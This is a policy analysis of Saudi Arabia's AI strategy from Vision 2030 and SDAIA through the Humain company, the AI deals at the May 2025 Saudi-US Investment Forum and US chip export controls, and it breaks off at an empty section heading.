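# Saudi Arabia's AI strategy before the Saudi-US Investment Forum of May 2025

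## Vision 2030, SDAIA, the 2020 strategy and the Global AI Summits

The Saudi-US Investment Forum took place in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, during US President Donald Trump's visit to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also Saudi Arabia's prime minister. Artificial intelligence was prominent at the forum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. The first two deals it listed were in technology: $20 billion from the Saudi company DataVolt for AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States, and $80 billion of technology investment in both countries by DataVolt and five American firms, including Google and Oracle. Associated Press' *Nvidia to send 18,000 AI chips to Saudi Arabia* (2025) covered a separate announcement by the American chip designer. Saudi Arabia had launched Humain, a state AI company, the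 day before the forum. The kingdom's older plans can help show how much of this it had prepared, and how early.

The oldest of those plans is Vision 2030, which the Saudi government published in 2016 to make the economy less dependent on oil. It covers tourism, schooling and the building of new cities as well as technology. In *Saudi Arabia* (2023), a brochure from the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), the crown prince said the country's investments were meant to "stimulate our economy and diversify our revenues". The Public Investment Fund (PIF) does much of that investing. It is the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, a pool of assets that the state owns and invests for profit and for policy. The crown prince chairs the fund, which owns most of the state's AI companies.

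An AI industry needs compute as well as money. Compute means the chips and data centres that train AI models and then run them for users, and it can be measured in chips or in the megawatts of power that a data centre draws. The main AI deals of May 2025 were about compute, but Saudi Arabia's earlier AI strategy included surprisingly little of it.

### SDAIA and its three bodies

King Salman created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) by royal decree on 30 August 2019. According to *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025), an entry in the Saudi online encyclopedia Saudipedia, the authority answers directly to the prime minister. The king held that office himself in 2019. The crown prince, who hosted the forum, was SDAIA's chairman by October 2020 and has since become prime minister as well, so the authority now answers directly to him. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President*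 still lists him as chairman of the board in 2026.

Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) listed eight other members of the first board. Four were the ministers one would expect in an economic project: finance, trade and investment, communications, and economy and planning. The other four were the interior minister, the national security adviser, the chief of general intelligence and the head of state security.

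The National Information Center, by far the oldest of the three bodies under SDAIA, began in 1979 as the Interior Ministry's computer centre and moved to SDAIA forty years later. It runs the government's cloud, the Absher platform, the Nafath system for logging in to public services, and the National Data Bank, which combines the records of separate agencies. Saudipedia's *National Information Center* (2021) reported that more than 240 government systems fed into the data bank. Estishraf, a unit inside the centre, analyses the data for government leaders.

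The National Data Management Office writes the rules on how agencies classify, share and publish data, and checks that they comply. The National Center for Artificial Intelligence is responsible for carrying out the AI strategy, doing research and building AI tools for the state. Both date from 2019. Two of the three bodies deal mainly with data, and the one with substantial operations came from the Interior Ministry. In its early years, SDAIA looks more like a data agency with an AI centre attached than the headquarters of an AI industry.

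DGA Group's *ASG Analysis* (2020), a consultancy's briefing for business clients, found it unclear how SDAIA would divide its work with the communications ministry, the telecoms regulator and the investment ministry. It also noted that SDAIA described the National Information Center as the host of all government data, which contradicted a 2019 policy allowing private cloud companies to hold the less sensitive data.

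### The 2020 strategy

SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, presented the national strategy on 21 October 2020. The document, SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), is 32 pages long and has six "dimensions", each with an objective attached:

- **Ambition:** to make the kingdom a global hub for data and AI, partly by hosting international events.
- **Skills:** to train a steady supply of Saudi specialists, starting in schools.
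- **Policies and regulations:** to pass "the most welcoming legislation" for AI businesses and talent.
- **Investment:** to set up funds and support services that draw in Saudi and foreign investors.
- **Research and innovation:** to strengthen research institutions and use new cities such as NEOM as test sites.
- **Ecosystem:** to spread the use of AI through shared platforms and plans for particular sectors.

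The priority sectors are education, government, healthcare, energy and mobility. SDAIA wanted AI to match schooling to the labour market, make the public sector more efficient, improve preventive care, increase energy capacity and make traffic safer. These aims are domestic, and the strategy's phases also put domestic use first. Until 2025, AI was to serve the national needs set out in Vision 2030. By 2030, the country would build strengths in a few niches. It would compete abroad as a leading economy "utilizing and exporting Data & AI" only after 2030, and SDAIA foresaw a new strategy for that phase.

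The press reported a slightly faster timeline. Sharma, in *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI*, cited an SDAIA statement that the kingdom would become one of the leading AI economies by 2030. Sharma also gave a place among the top 15 nations in AI as a goal for that year. Saudipedia repeats the ranking goal, but it does not appear in the strategy's own list of targets, which follows.

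| Area | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Basic training in data and AI | about 40% of the workforce |
| Specialists | about 15,000 |
| Experts | about 5,000 |
| Foreign direct investment, cumulative | about SAR 30 billion ($8 billion) |
| Domestic investment, cumulative | about SAR 45 billion ($12 billion) |
| Start-ups | about 300 |
| Peer-reviewed publications | top 20 countries |
| Open data index | top 10 countries |
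| Legislation | "high maturity", with no measure attached |

None of the strategy's targets concerns chips or data-centre capacity, and the text gives no figures for processors or megawatts. SDAIA did promise a "groundbreaking" infrastructure under the sixth dimension and considered a robust digital infrastructure for developers very important. The gap is large in hindsight but was less obvious at the time. SDAIA was writing two years before ChatGPT and considered data the scarce resource, twice comparing it to oil. The strategy mentions growing computing power mainly as a worldwide trend from which Saudi Arabia could benefit. By February 2026 the emphasis had changed. In MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026), the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, named investment in computing as a way to make the kingdom a global hub.

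The 2020 targets were also for a much smaller undertaking than the one presented at the forum. SDAIA hoped for SAR 75 billion (about $20 billion) of investment over ten years from all investors, including the Saudi government. DataVolt's plan for the United States, one item at the forum, came to the same figure. The two are not strictly comparable, since SDAIA's target was for money spent in Saudi Arabia and DataVolt's plan was for investment abroad.

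SDAIA cited multi-billion-dollar Saudi investments in four foreign companies, Tesla, Uber, SoftBank and Virgin Group, as evidence of the country's commitment to AI. The document is less detailed about what would happen inside the kingdom, and DGA Group remarked on how little concrete information it gave about implementation. However, the roadmap schedules trial initiatives for 2021, more of them for 2022 and 2023, and faster execution across the country for 2024 and 2025. The forum therefore fell in the final year of the stage for national needs, five years before the stage for exports.

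### Centralised data and its critics

SDAIA's strategy lists the state's control of its own data among Saudi Arabia's advantages, though not compute. It describes a "unique centralized ecosystem" with a single authoritative source for all government data, one cloud for all government entities, and one platform for analysing all the data. An AI system that serves the entire government needs to use health records, school records and traffic data together, which is hard when each ministry keeps them in its own format. SDAIA also promised that from 2025 agencies would publish their data by default, unless doing so endangered security, data protection or privacy.

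Rights groups have mostly criticised cloud projects and the data protection law rather than the strategy itself, but their criticism applies at least as strongly to centralised data. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2023) includes a call by 18 organisations for Microsoft to suspend a planned cloud data centre in the kingdom. The organisations argued that the new data protection law gave state agencies sweeping powers to obtain personal data, and that the authorities could use a vaguely worded cybercrime law to force Microsoft to hand over user information. They also pointed to the government's record, including the case of two Twitter employees accused in 2019 of accessing dissidents' data and later charged with spying for Saudi Arabia. Microsoft told Human Rights Watch that it had principles for operating in such countries, and asked that its answers stay off the record.

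HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Mapping Tech Companies' Cloud Expansion in the Gulf* (2025) reported that Gulf governments, or entities close to them, are partners in most of the relevant data centres, including Google's Saudi cloud region. *Saudi Arabia*, a country report by the American democracy watchdog Freedom House, judged that the data protection law had many of the safeguards usual in strong privacy laws, but that its provisions for government access undermined them. The report's 2025 edition gave the kingdom 25 out of 100 for internet freedom and 0 out of 6 on state surveillance.

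The law itself largely bears the critics out. King Salman enacted it in September 2021, and after amendments it took effect on 14 September 2023. Its English text, the Saudi government's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), gives people the right to know why an organisation collects their data, to see and correct the data, and to have them destroyed when no longer needed. As a rule an organisation needs consent. The exceptions for public bodies are broad, however:

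- Under Article 6, a public body needs no consent when it processes data for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements.
- Under Article 9, it may restrict a person's access to their own data on security grounds.
- Under Article 10, it may collect data from third parties, and use data for a new purpose, where public interest or security requires it.
- Under Article 15, any organisation may disclose data to a public body that asks for them on similar grounds.

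Article 16 forbids certain disclosures, such as those that would put an individual's safety at risk, but the prohibition does not extend to disclosures that public bodies request under Article 15. Implementing regulations can add controls. Even so, a ministry can lawfully share a record that someone gave it for one purpose with another ministry for a different purpose, and a shared data bank makes this technically simple. The law's text does not show how often Saudi agencies share data this way.

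The Saudi side has responded mostly by pointing to the Personal Data Protection Law and its enforcement. In Saudi Gazette's *Personal Data Protection Law and its executive regulations come into force* (2023), legal experts described it as the country's first comprehensive law of its kind, aimed at protecting individual privacy. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, later reported that SDAIA's committees had issued 48 decisions in a year against organisations that broke the law, for example by sending marketing messages without consent or disclosing data without legal grounds. Alsubaie, in *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement*, dates these decisions to 2025 and calls that year a turning point. Another argument is that the government's digital platforms are useful. ITU's *Saudi Arabia 20-Year Country Report* credits platforms such as Absher and the health and permit app Tawakkalna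 with transforming public services.

The penalties matter because a privacy law is worth little without enforcement, but they do not answer the objection, which concerns what the state may lawfully do. SDAIA is also awkwardly placed to judge that, because it enforces the law and, through the National Information Center, holds the government's data. A complaint about the data bank would therefore go to the agency that runs it. American companies that store data in the kingdom take on part of this problem. Human Rights Watch and other groups had already opposed the Saudi cloud plans of Google, one of the firms in the forum's $80 billion item.

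### Ethics without AI safety

The strategy's commitments on ethics are general. SDAIA wanted "ethical" applications, promised the best ethical standards available, and announced a framework to guide the country's standards for data protection and privacy. It presented this partly as a service to investors, who need stable rules. New cities would be used to develop ethical frameworks as well as to test technology. The strategy does not define unethical uses of AI or specify who could stop them.

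The 2020 strategy does not discuss AI safety, meaning the prevention of harm from systems that fail, are misused or escape human control. The word "safety" occurs only in connection with roads and traffic. SDAIA named data protection, automation and cybersecurity as emerging challenges but did not elaborate. Few people in government were discussing the dangers of advanced AI in 2020, so the omission is due more to the date than to anything specific to Saudi Arabia. More specific documents came later. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Saudi Arabia* lists a Responsible AI Policy from 2026 that deals with bias, privacy violations and misuse, and DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) describes a new AI Risk Management Framework as non-binding.

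### The three summits

The strategy's first dimension called for events that would raise the kingdom's international profile, and the Global AI Summit was the main one. SDAIA planned it as an annual meeting, but it has taken place every two years, in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

| Summit | Attendance | Agreements | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | online, two days | no comparable count | launch of the national strategy |
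| September 2022 | more than 15,000 | more than 40 | Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration; training programme with Google Cloud |
| September 2024 | more than 30,000 | more than 80 | ALLaM; Riyadh Charter; memoranda with Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM |

The first summit is a poor baseline because the pandemic delayed it from March to October and moved it online. Attendance and the number of agreements both doubled between the second and third summits, according to SDAIA's promotional press releases. SDAIA counted anything from a training course to a plan for data centres as an agreement. Most of the agreements seem to have been memoranda of understanding, statements of intent that usually don't bind either side to spend or deliver anything.

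SDAIA's *The Global AI Summit Wraps Up in Riyadh* (2022) reports that the members of the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, signed a declaration in 2022 on using AI for the benefit of people and nations. Saudi Arabia said it would join a World Bank partnership that helps developing countries with digital technology, and Google Cloud and SDAIA launched free training for 25,000 women over five years. These outcomes fit the strategy's aims of visibility and skills, and none of them would have required advanced chips in the kingdom.

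At the 2024 Global AI Summit, SDAIA and the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) presented the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World, which SDAIA's *Global Dialogue on AI-Led Innovation, Governance, and Impact on Humanity* (2024) describes as a framework for developing AI in line with Islamic values. SDAIA also released guidelines on deepfakes for public comment and signed a memorandum on training with the Chinese company Huawei.

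The summit also brought a product, ALLaM, a large language model (the type of system behind chatbots) made for Arabic and developed under SDAIA. SDAIA's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action to Guarantee AI Innovation* (2024) called it the most advanced Arabic model in the world, without giving a test result. ALLaM is the clearest case of SDAIA following its own plan. The strategy had listed some 420 million Arabic speakers among the country's advantages and set a goal of strength in chosen niches by 2030, and an Arabic model is an obvious niche for Saudi Arabia. Humain later offered the model as its own product.

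The summit produced three memoranda with American companies. Microsoft Arabia would work with SDAIA on Arabic language models, and IBM would work with it on a centre of excellence for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The third memorandum, with Nvidia, was to expand AI infrastructure across the kingdom. Compute thus appeared among a summit's results for the first time, eight months before Nvidia's chips made news in May 2025. SDAIA did not specify a number of chips, a sum of money or a date. The memorandum is good evidence that the Saudis wanted Nvidia's hardware before Trump's visit, but it does little to show that they had a detailed plan for getting it.

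In August 2026 SDAIA postponed the fourth summit to 7–9 September 2027, as Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026) reported. It said the summit's international partners had jointly asked for more time to consult on the programme because AI was developing so fast. SDAIA still hosted the UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics in Riyadh in September 2026, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026) reported, so the delay does not necessarily indicate a loss of interest.

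## The case that the forum carried out a Saudi plan

On one reading of the forum, the Saudis had already decided what they wanted from American technology companies, and Trump's visit gave them an occasion to announce it. The PIF presented Humain in roughly this way on 12 May 2025, in a launch statement that a consultancy acting for the fund circulated in OMalia's *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025). The PIF described Humain as a "unified operating company" that would streamline the kingdom's data-centre projects, buy hardware and offer Arabic language models. It presented these plans as part of its existing work to diversify the economy, and cited an index that had ranked Saudi Arabia first in the world for government AI strategy in 2024.

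Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, makes the fullest version of the argument in *Saudi Arabia's AI ambition, and what it means for the United States* (2025). He traces the ambition to Vision 2030. Oil has historically brought in about 80% of Saudi export revenue, and the government wants other exports. AI data centres need a great deal of electricity, which Saudi Arabia can produce cheaply, so it could sell computing power to emerging markets in Africa and Asia. The deals with Nvidia, Amazon and Qualcomm are steps in that direction. Soliman also writes that the Saudis timed Humain's launch for Trump's visit, so his claim is about the direction of Saudi policy rather than its timetable.

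Other observers agreed. In Goldman's *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (2025), Martin Makaryan, a policy analyst at Johns Hopkins, said Humain essentially embodied the kingdom's AI ambitions. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane, thought Saudi leaders "really believe the promises of Silicon Valley executives" and expect early investment in AI to bring in sizeable non-oil revenue.

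If there was a plan, it should have left traces before the visit, and it did.

### From Alat to LEAP

By early 2024 the PIF had already set up one company on the scale of its later AI plans. The crown prince announced Alat, a maker of electronics and other advanced goods, on 1 February 2024, with a stated $100 billion from the fund. Middle East AI News' *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group* reports that two weeks later Alat had a chief executive, Amit Midha, formerly of the computer maker Dell, and that a week after that he announced a string of deals, including a joint venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank. It adds that in early March, at LEAP, an annual technology conference in Riyadh, Alat announced a partnership to create a national semiconductor initiative. Alat is not an AI company, but it set a pattern of PIF money, the crown prince as chairman,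 and large foreign partners soon after the launch.

The PIF was also looking for partners in AI itself. *Saudi Arabia plans $100 billion AI powerhouse to rival UAE tech hub*, a November 2024 Bloomberg report by Nair, Martin and Ludlow, cites unnamed sources who said in March that the PIF was in early talks with Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, about an AI investment fund of up to $40 billion, which the PIF wanted to run at first. The PIF was also building an AI hub with Google. One person told the journalists that the partners planned to invest $5 billion to $10 billion in the hub and that the work would include Arabic language models.

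The state oil company, Aramco, was further along with hardware. It formed a subsidiary, Aramco Digital, in 2023. Under Tareq Amin, the chief executive who went on to run Humain, Aramco Digital partnered with the American chip start-up Groq. Groq's chips are for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers users' requests. Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* reports that the resulting cluster had 19,000 chips and went online in early 2025. Saudi Arabia therefore had a large AI cluster running on American, non-Nvidia chips before the forum.

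At the next LEAP, in February 2025, Saudi Arabia announced more than $14.9 billion of AI investments, including $1.5 billion for Groq to deliver more chips and expand its data centre in Dammam, as Soliman noted in an analysis for the Middle East Institute before the forum. The total is about three quarters of the $20 billion that SDAIA had hoped to attract over the decade. Soliman also counted 33 data centres in the kingdom and 42 more in development. The new ones would add about 2.2 gigawatts, nearly seven times the existing capacity, though he did not estimate how much of this was for AI.

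This evidence varies in strength. The state and its companies publicly announced Alat, the Groq expansion and the LEAP commitments. Reports of the Andreessen Horowitz talks, the sum for the Google hub and the plan that most resembles Humain rely on anonymous sources.

### Project Transcendence

The Saudi plan is Project Transcendence. Nair and colleagues reported on it, citing "people familiar with the matter" who asked for anonymity because the plans were not yet public. The Saudi government did not immediately respond to their request for comment.

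According to these people, the state would back a new AI entity with as much as $100 billion, though the eventual amount could be as low as $50 billion. The entity would invest in start-ups and in data centres and other infrastructure, recruit talent to the kingdom, develop the local industry and encourage technology companies to commit resources there. One person said another aim was to narrow the gap with the United States and China in AI expertise.

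The project would be structured like Alat: it would team up with large, established technology companies, and the Saudis would help with infrastructure and capital. It might eventually include several government bodies, and the Google hub might serve as its starting point. Saudi officials had also told others that they wanted a national champion at least as big as G42, the AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi.

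The comparison with G42 suggests that Saudi Arabia wanted to compete with the United Arab Emirates, a motive missing from the 2020 strategy. SDAIA had started from domestic needs such as schools, hospitals and traffic, which require only a limited amount of AI, whereas a company that has to match an Emirati rival must be large whatever the demand at home. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Goldman that the Saudis had the money and the size of economy to compete with the Emirates. Such a rivalry would explain much of the increase in scale without any US involvement.

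The timing also supports the view that the plan was Saudi. Middle East AI News reported that rumours of a $100 billion AI group had circulated at the Future Investment Initiative, an annual conference in Riyadh, the week before Bloomberg published its story. The conference took place at the end of October 2024, a few days before Trump won the US presidential election, so the Saudis are very unlikely to have invented the idea for his visit. Still, this is only evidence of an intention, and nobody has published a budget or a decision behind it.

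### Humain's launch and make-up

Humain launched six months after the Bloomberg report. The crown prince chairs it and the PIF owns it. Its business covers data centres, cloud infrastructure, AI models, and applications for customers in sectors such as energy and healthcare. At the launch, the PIF did not state Humain's capital or mention Project Transcendence.

Much of the company came from existing parts of the state. ALLaM came out of work with SDAIA, and Amin came from Aramco Digital. By October 2025 the PIF had transferred another of its companies, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, to Humain. That month, Zawya reported, the PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet under which Aramco would take a significant minority stake and contribute its own AI assets. Middle East AI News counted Aramco Digital and the Groq cluster among these assets, but the PIF and Aramco gave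 no details. This looks like the merging of scattered projects, which the PIF had promised in May.

However, most of the merging came after the forum. Alat signed its first deals about three weeks after its announcement, whereas Humain took one day. Nvidia and the other American companies must have been negotiating before Humain was publicly announced, which is a sign of preparation. The speed could also mean that the Saudis launched the company early to have it ready for Trump. Amin has been frank about how little there was at first. In *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, an interview from September 2026, he told Martin (2026) that what they had discussed a year earlier "was a PowerPoint, it was a vision". Most likely, the company was not yet ready when its partners were.

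### The forum's AI deals

In *Nvidia, AWS and AMD announce Humain AI partnerships on Trump's Saudi visit*, Combs quoted Soliman as impressed by how fast the PIF had moved "from just being investors to being partners". SDAIA had cited Saudi stakes in companies like Tesla and Uber as proof of commitment in 2020, but by 2025 the plan was for the PIF's own company to build and operate the technology. The five main AI deals varied widely in how firm they were.

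The Nvidia deal comes closest to a purchase. Nvidia (2025) announced that Humain would build data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years, using several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. The first phase was a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips, which Arab News reported Nvidia would ship to the kingdom. Neither source gave a price or a delivery date, and the later phases were only plans. Nvidia also said it would deploy up to 5,000 chips with SDAIA, with which it had signed a memorandum at the 2024 summit. This is the most direct link between SDAIA's earlier work and the forum, but it is fairly small compared with Humain's plans.

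AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, said that it and Humain would jointly invest up to $10 billion over five years in 500 megawatts of compute, in data centres from Saudi Arabia to the United States (AMD, 2025). AMD would supply chips and software, while Humain would handle the buildings, power and fibre connections. The companies did not say how they would divide the cost. In November they announced a joint venture with the network equipment maker Cisco, with a goal of up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 (AMD, 2025).

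Amazon's deal was also a joint plan, although Soliman and others credited the whole sum to Amazon. In *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption*, Amazon described "plans to invest" more than $5 billion jointly with Humain in data centres, cloud services and training. The money would be in addition to the $5.3 billion Amazon was already spending on a Saudi cloud region. Amazon tied the project to Vision 2030 and to a 2024 Saudi pledge to build an AI-powered economy. This helps the case for a Saudi plan only a little, because a company courting the Saudi state has reason to praise its strategy.

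Qualcomm, another American chip designer, signed only a memorandum of understanding. It and Humain "intend to" build data centres for inference, supply them with Qualcomm processors, and put ALLaM on devices that use Qualcomm chips (Qualcomm, 2025). Qualcomm would also open a chip design centre with the communications ministry. In October the two companies set a target of 200 megawatts, starting in 2026.

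DataVolt's $20 billion investment was also a plan, and it fits the Saudi strategy least. The money was to be spent in the United States, by a company separate from Humain. The investment may earn a return for DataVolt's Saudi owners, but it adds no compute to the kingdom. Soliman sees it as half of an exchange in which capital and technology flow both ways. That is plausible, but if so, American wishes shaped this part of the package at least as much as Vision 2030 did.

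A later Humain plan allows a rough estimate of how much of the Nvidia deal was close to a purchase. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), Humain planned in October 2026 to install about 27,000 Nvidia chips with up to 84 megawatts of capacity. The calculation for the first 18,000 chips of 2025 is then:

- 84 megawatts ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per chip
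- 18,000 chips × 3.1 kilowatts ≈ 56 megawatts
- 56 megawatts ÷ 500 megawatts ≈ 11%, or about a ninth

This estimate is rough because the 84 megawatts cover two generations of chips. About 6,000 are B300s, which belong to the same Blackwell family as the GB300 and share 14 megawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts each. The other 21,000 belong to the newer Vera Rubin generation and need more power each. At the B300's rate, the first 18,000 chips would need only 42 megawatts, a twelfth of the total.

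Nvidia's figures imply an even lower estimate. If "several hundred thousand" means at least 300,000 chips, 500 megawatts would supply at most 1.7 kilowatts per chip, or about 30 megawatts for the first 18,000. The companies may also differ in whether they count cooling and other equipment. On any of these estimates, those 18,000 chips, the firmest part of the deal, accounted for about a tenth of the announced capacity or less.

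### Humain and Transcendence compared

| Reported of Project Transcendence | Humain and the forum | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| $50–100 billion in total | no total for Humain; shared plans of up to $10 billion with AMD and over $5 billion with Amazon | unknown |
| Data centres and other infrastructure | up to 500 megawatts each with Nvidia and AMD; Amazon's AI Zone | close |
| Large technology companies as partners | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Qualcomm | close |
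| Structure like Alat's | PIF as owner, crown prince as chairman | close |
| Recruiting talent and building expertise | training by Nvidia and Amazon; Qualcomm's design centre | partial |
| Several government bodies | ALLaM from SDAIA; separate Nvidia projects for SDAIA and Aramco Digital | partial |
| Money for start-ups | a general mandate to invest, but no start-up fund at launch | weak |
| Google hub as possible starting point | Google in the $80 billion item, but not in these Humain deals | weak |
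| At least as big as G42 | no stated size | unknown |
| No mention of data centres abroad | DataVolt's $20 billion for the United States | none |

No public source confirms that Humain is Project Transcendence under another name. The closest is Benzinga's *Mohammed bin Salman launches Saudi AI firm Humain*, which says Humain "appears to have emerged out of" the project but cites no source.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. The crown prince chairs the PIF and Alat, so he would probably have chaired any large AI company that the fund set up, and any such company would have needed data centres and American partners. Transcendence's more distinctive features are the sum, the Google hub and the money for start-ups, and the match on these is poor or unknown. Humain disclosed its first start-up investment only in November 2025, when it led a $900 million funding round for the Californian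 video company Luma AI (Bloomberg, 2025, *Saudi’s Humain Backs AI Video Startup Luma at $4 Billion Value*). In September 2026 it had not yet launched its planned $10 billion venture fund (Martin, 2026, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*).

Soliman's claim that the PIF has already allocated more than $40 billion to AI ventures, including Humain, could fill the gap on money. But he gives no source or breakdown, and $40 billion is also the upper limit of the fund that the PIF had discussed with Andreessen Horowitz. OECD's *HumAIn* (2026), an entry that Saudi Arabia's national contact point added to a policy database, repeats the claim in almost the same words, so it probably isn't independent support.

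### A larger plan on an earlier schedule

Even if Humain did grow out of Transcendence, the plan was no longer the one that SDAIA had published. The 2020 strategy aimed for about $20 billion of investment by 2030, and the figures reported for Transcendence are two and a half to five times that. SDAIA counted money from all investors, including foreign ones, while Bloomberg's sources described a single state-backed entity, so the state's own role grew by more than these ratios suggest.

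Saudi Arabia could have enlarged its 2020 plan without abandoning it, and the LEAP commitments show that its ambitions had outgrown the old targets before Trump arrived. But the plan's growth between 2020 and 2025 weakens the 2020 document as an explanation for the forum. If the forum carried out a Saudi plan, it was more likely whatever the PIF was preparing in 2024, most of which is known only from anonymous sources.

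The schedule changed too. In 2020 SDAIA had reserved exports for the years after 2030, and Nair and colleagues still described that schedule in November 2024. By June 2025 Soliman was writing that the kingdom meant to make selling compute abroad its main AI business. Humain has since moved in that direction. Luma agreed to be the anchor customer for one of Humain's large data centres. Of the 84 megawatts in the October 2026 plan, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That project's target date is June 2027, subject to final agreements, at least three years earlier than SDAIA had planned to start exporting.

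Humain's planned export also differs from Arabic AI, the strategy's natural niche. Amin told Martin that creating ALLaM took about 4,000 chips, less than a quarter of the first Nvidia order. A country that mainly wanted Arabic models for its own ministries would not have needed several hundred thousand chips. Humain's plans make more sense for a business that rents out compute, and its first known large customers are American rather than the African and Asian ones Soliman had in mind.

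## The case that US chip policy decided the outcome

Humain's plans depended on chips that Saudi Arabia does not make. Its main suppliers (Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Groq) are all American, and the most advanced AI chips need an export licence, which is the US Commerce Department's permission to sell them to a specific foreign buyer. On this view, the Saudis had money, a rough design for a state AI company and willing partners by 2024, but still needed American consent. The deals came in May 2025 because Washington changed its policy that month, and Washington has since set the number of chips the kingdom receives and the conditions attached to them.

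The dates seem to fit the claim that US chip policy decided the outcome. On 13 May David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told the forum that the administration would rescind a Biden-era limit on chip exports, as Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported from Riyadh. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of US policy, treats Gulf officials' hopes of getting the best American chips as central to the plans of mid-2025. But the explanation works only if the change made a difference to Saudi buyers, which depends on the details of the rules.

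### The controls from 2023 to 2025

The first restriction became public on 28 August 2023, when Nvidia disclosed in a company filing that it now needed US government licences to sell some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. These were then its best chips for AI. Nvidia did not name the countries or give a reason, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*. A year earlier, US officials had told the company that an existing rule was meant to keep its chips from military users in China.

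In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to several of its "country groups", which sort destinations by perceived risk, but exempted countries that were also in certain more favoured groups. The extended requirement covered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The law firm Wilson Sonsini explained that the department wanted to stop companies from countries of concern from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. Officials would still presume approval for a buyer in Saudi Arabia unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China, according to another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2023).

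Approval could take a long time. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the government had delayed licences for both Gulf states during a national security review. Officials feared that buyers would resell the chips to China, that Chinese companies would use them through the cloud, or that someone would use them to develop military equipment.

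The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, would have added a cap on the computing power Saudi Arabia could buy. Under its three tiers, the United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, arms-embargoed countries would normally get nothing, and most other countries, including Saudi Arabia, fell in between. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set national allocations of computing power for this middle tier. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) explained that officials would presume approval until a country had used up its allocation, and would then refuse further licences.

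The caps had exceptions that could have accommodated part of what Saudi Arabia later announced. Small orders did not count toward the caps. An American cloud company could apply for a "universal" authorisation and then place up to 7% of its advanced chips in any one second-tier country, without using that country's allocation. A Saudi company could apply for a "national" authorisation with its own allocation. In return, it would have had to meet the requirements on ownership, personnel, cybersecurity and supply chains listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Amazon's AI Zone might therefore have gone ahead under the rule. Humain could also have sought chips through a national authorisation, but only up to the limit of its allocation.

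The caps never applied. Exporters had 120 days to prepare, until 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, a plan officials had made known some days earlier. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the department never formally rescinded the rule, so it remains in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office to examine the announcement, and the office found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was subject to the law on congressional review.

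The 120-day delay before the caps applied also weakens the argument from timing. The January publication date set the deadline at 15 May, so the administration had to act that week to stop the caps from applying, regardless of Trump's trip. Saudi Arabia was also far from the only country to object. AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* described strong opposition from the countries concerned and from Nvidia and AMD, and the European Commission welcomed the withdrawal. The visit probably still played some part, since the department cited damage to diplomacy in the Middle East as one reason for the withdrawal.

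### What Saudi buyers still needed

The licence requirement of October 2023 survived the withdrawal, so a Saudi company needed a licence for Nvidia's best chips both before and after 13 May 2025. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the Commerce Department explained that since that date it had enforced the requirement only for the country groups covered in 2023, which include Saudi Arabia, and for companies based in embargoed countries or Macau. O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, contains a passage that reads as if exporters could now ship to Saudi Arabia without a licence, but a later passage correctly states that they still needed approval.

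So the diffusion rule can't have been what kept Humain from getting chips. Its withdrawal removed a future limit on the total and showed that the new administration was inclined to grant export licences. That mattered because officials had a lot of discretion over them. Karen Young, an analyst quoted by DW, thought it helped the Saudis that Trump treated access to chips as a "transactional issue" rather than a security one.

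### Chinese researchers and American chips

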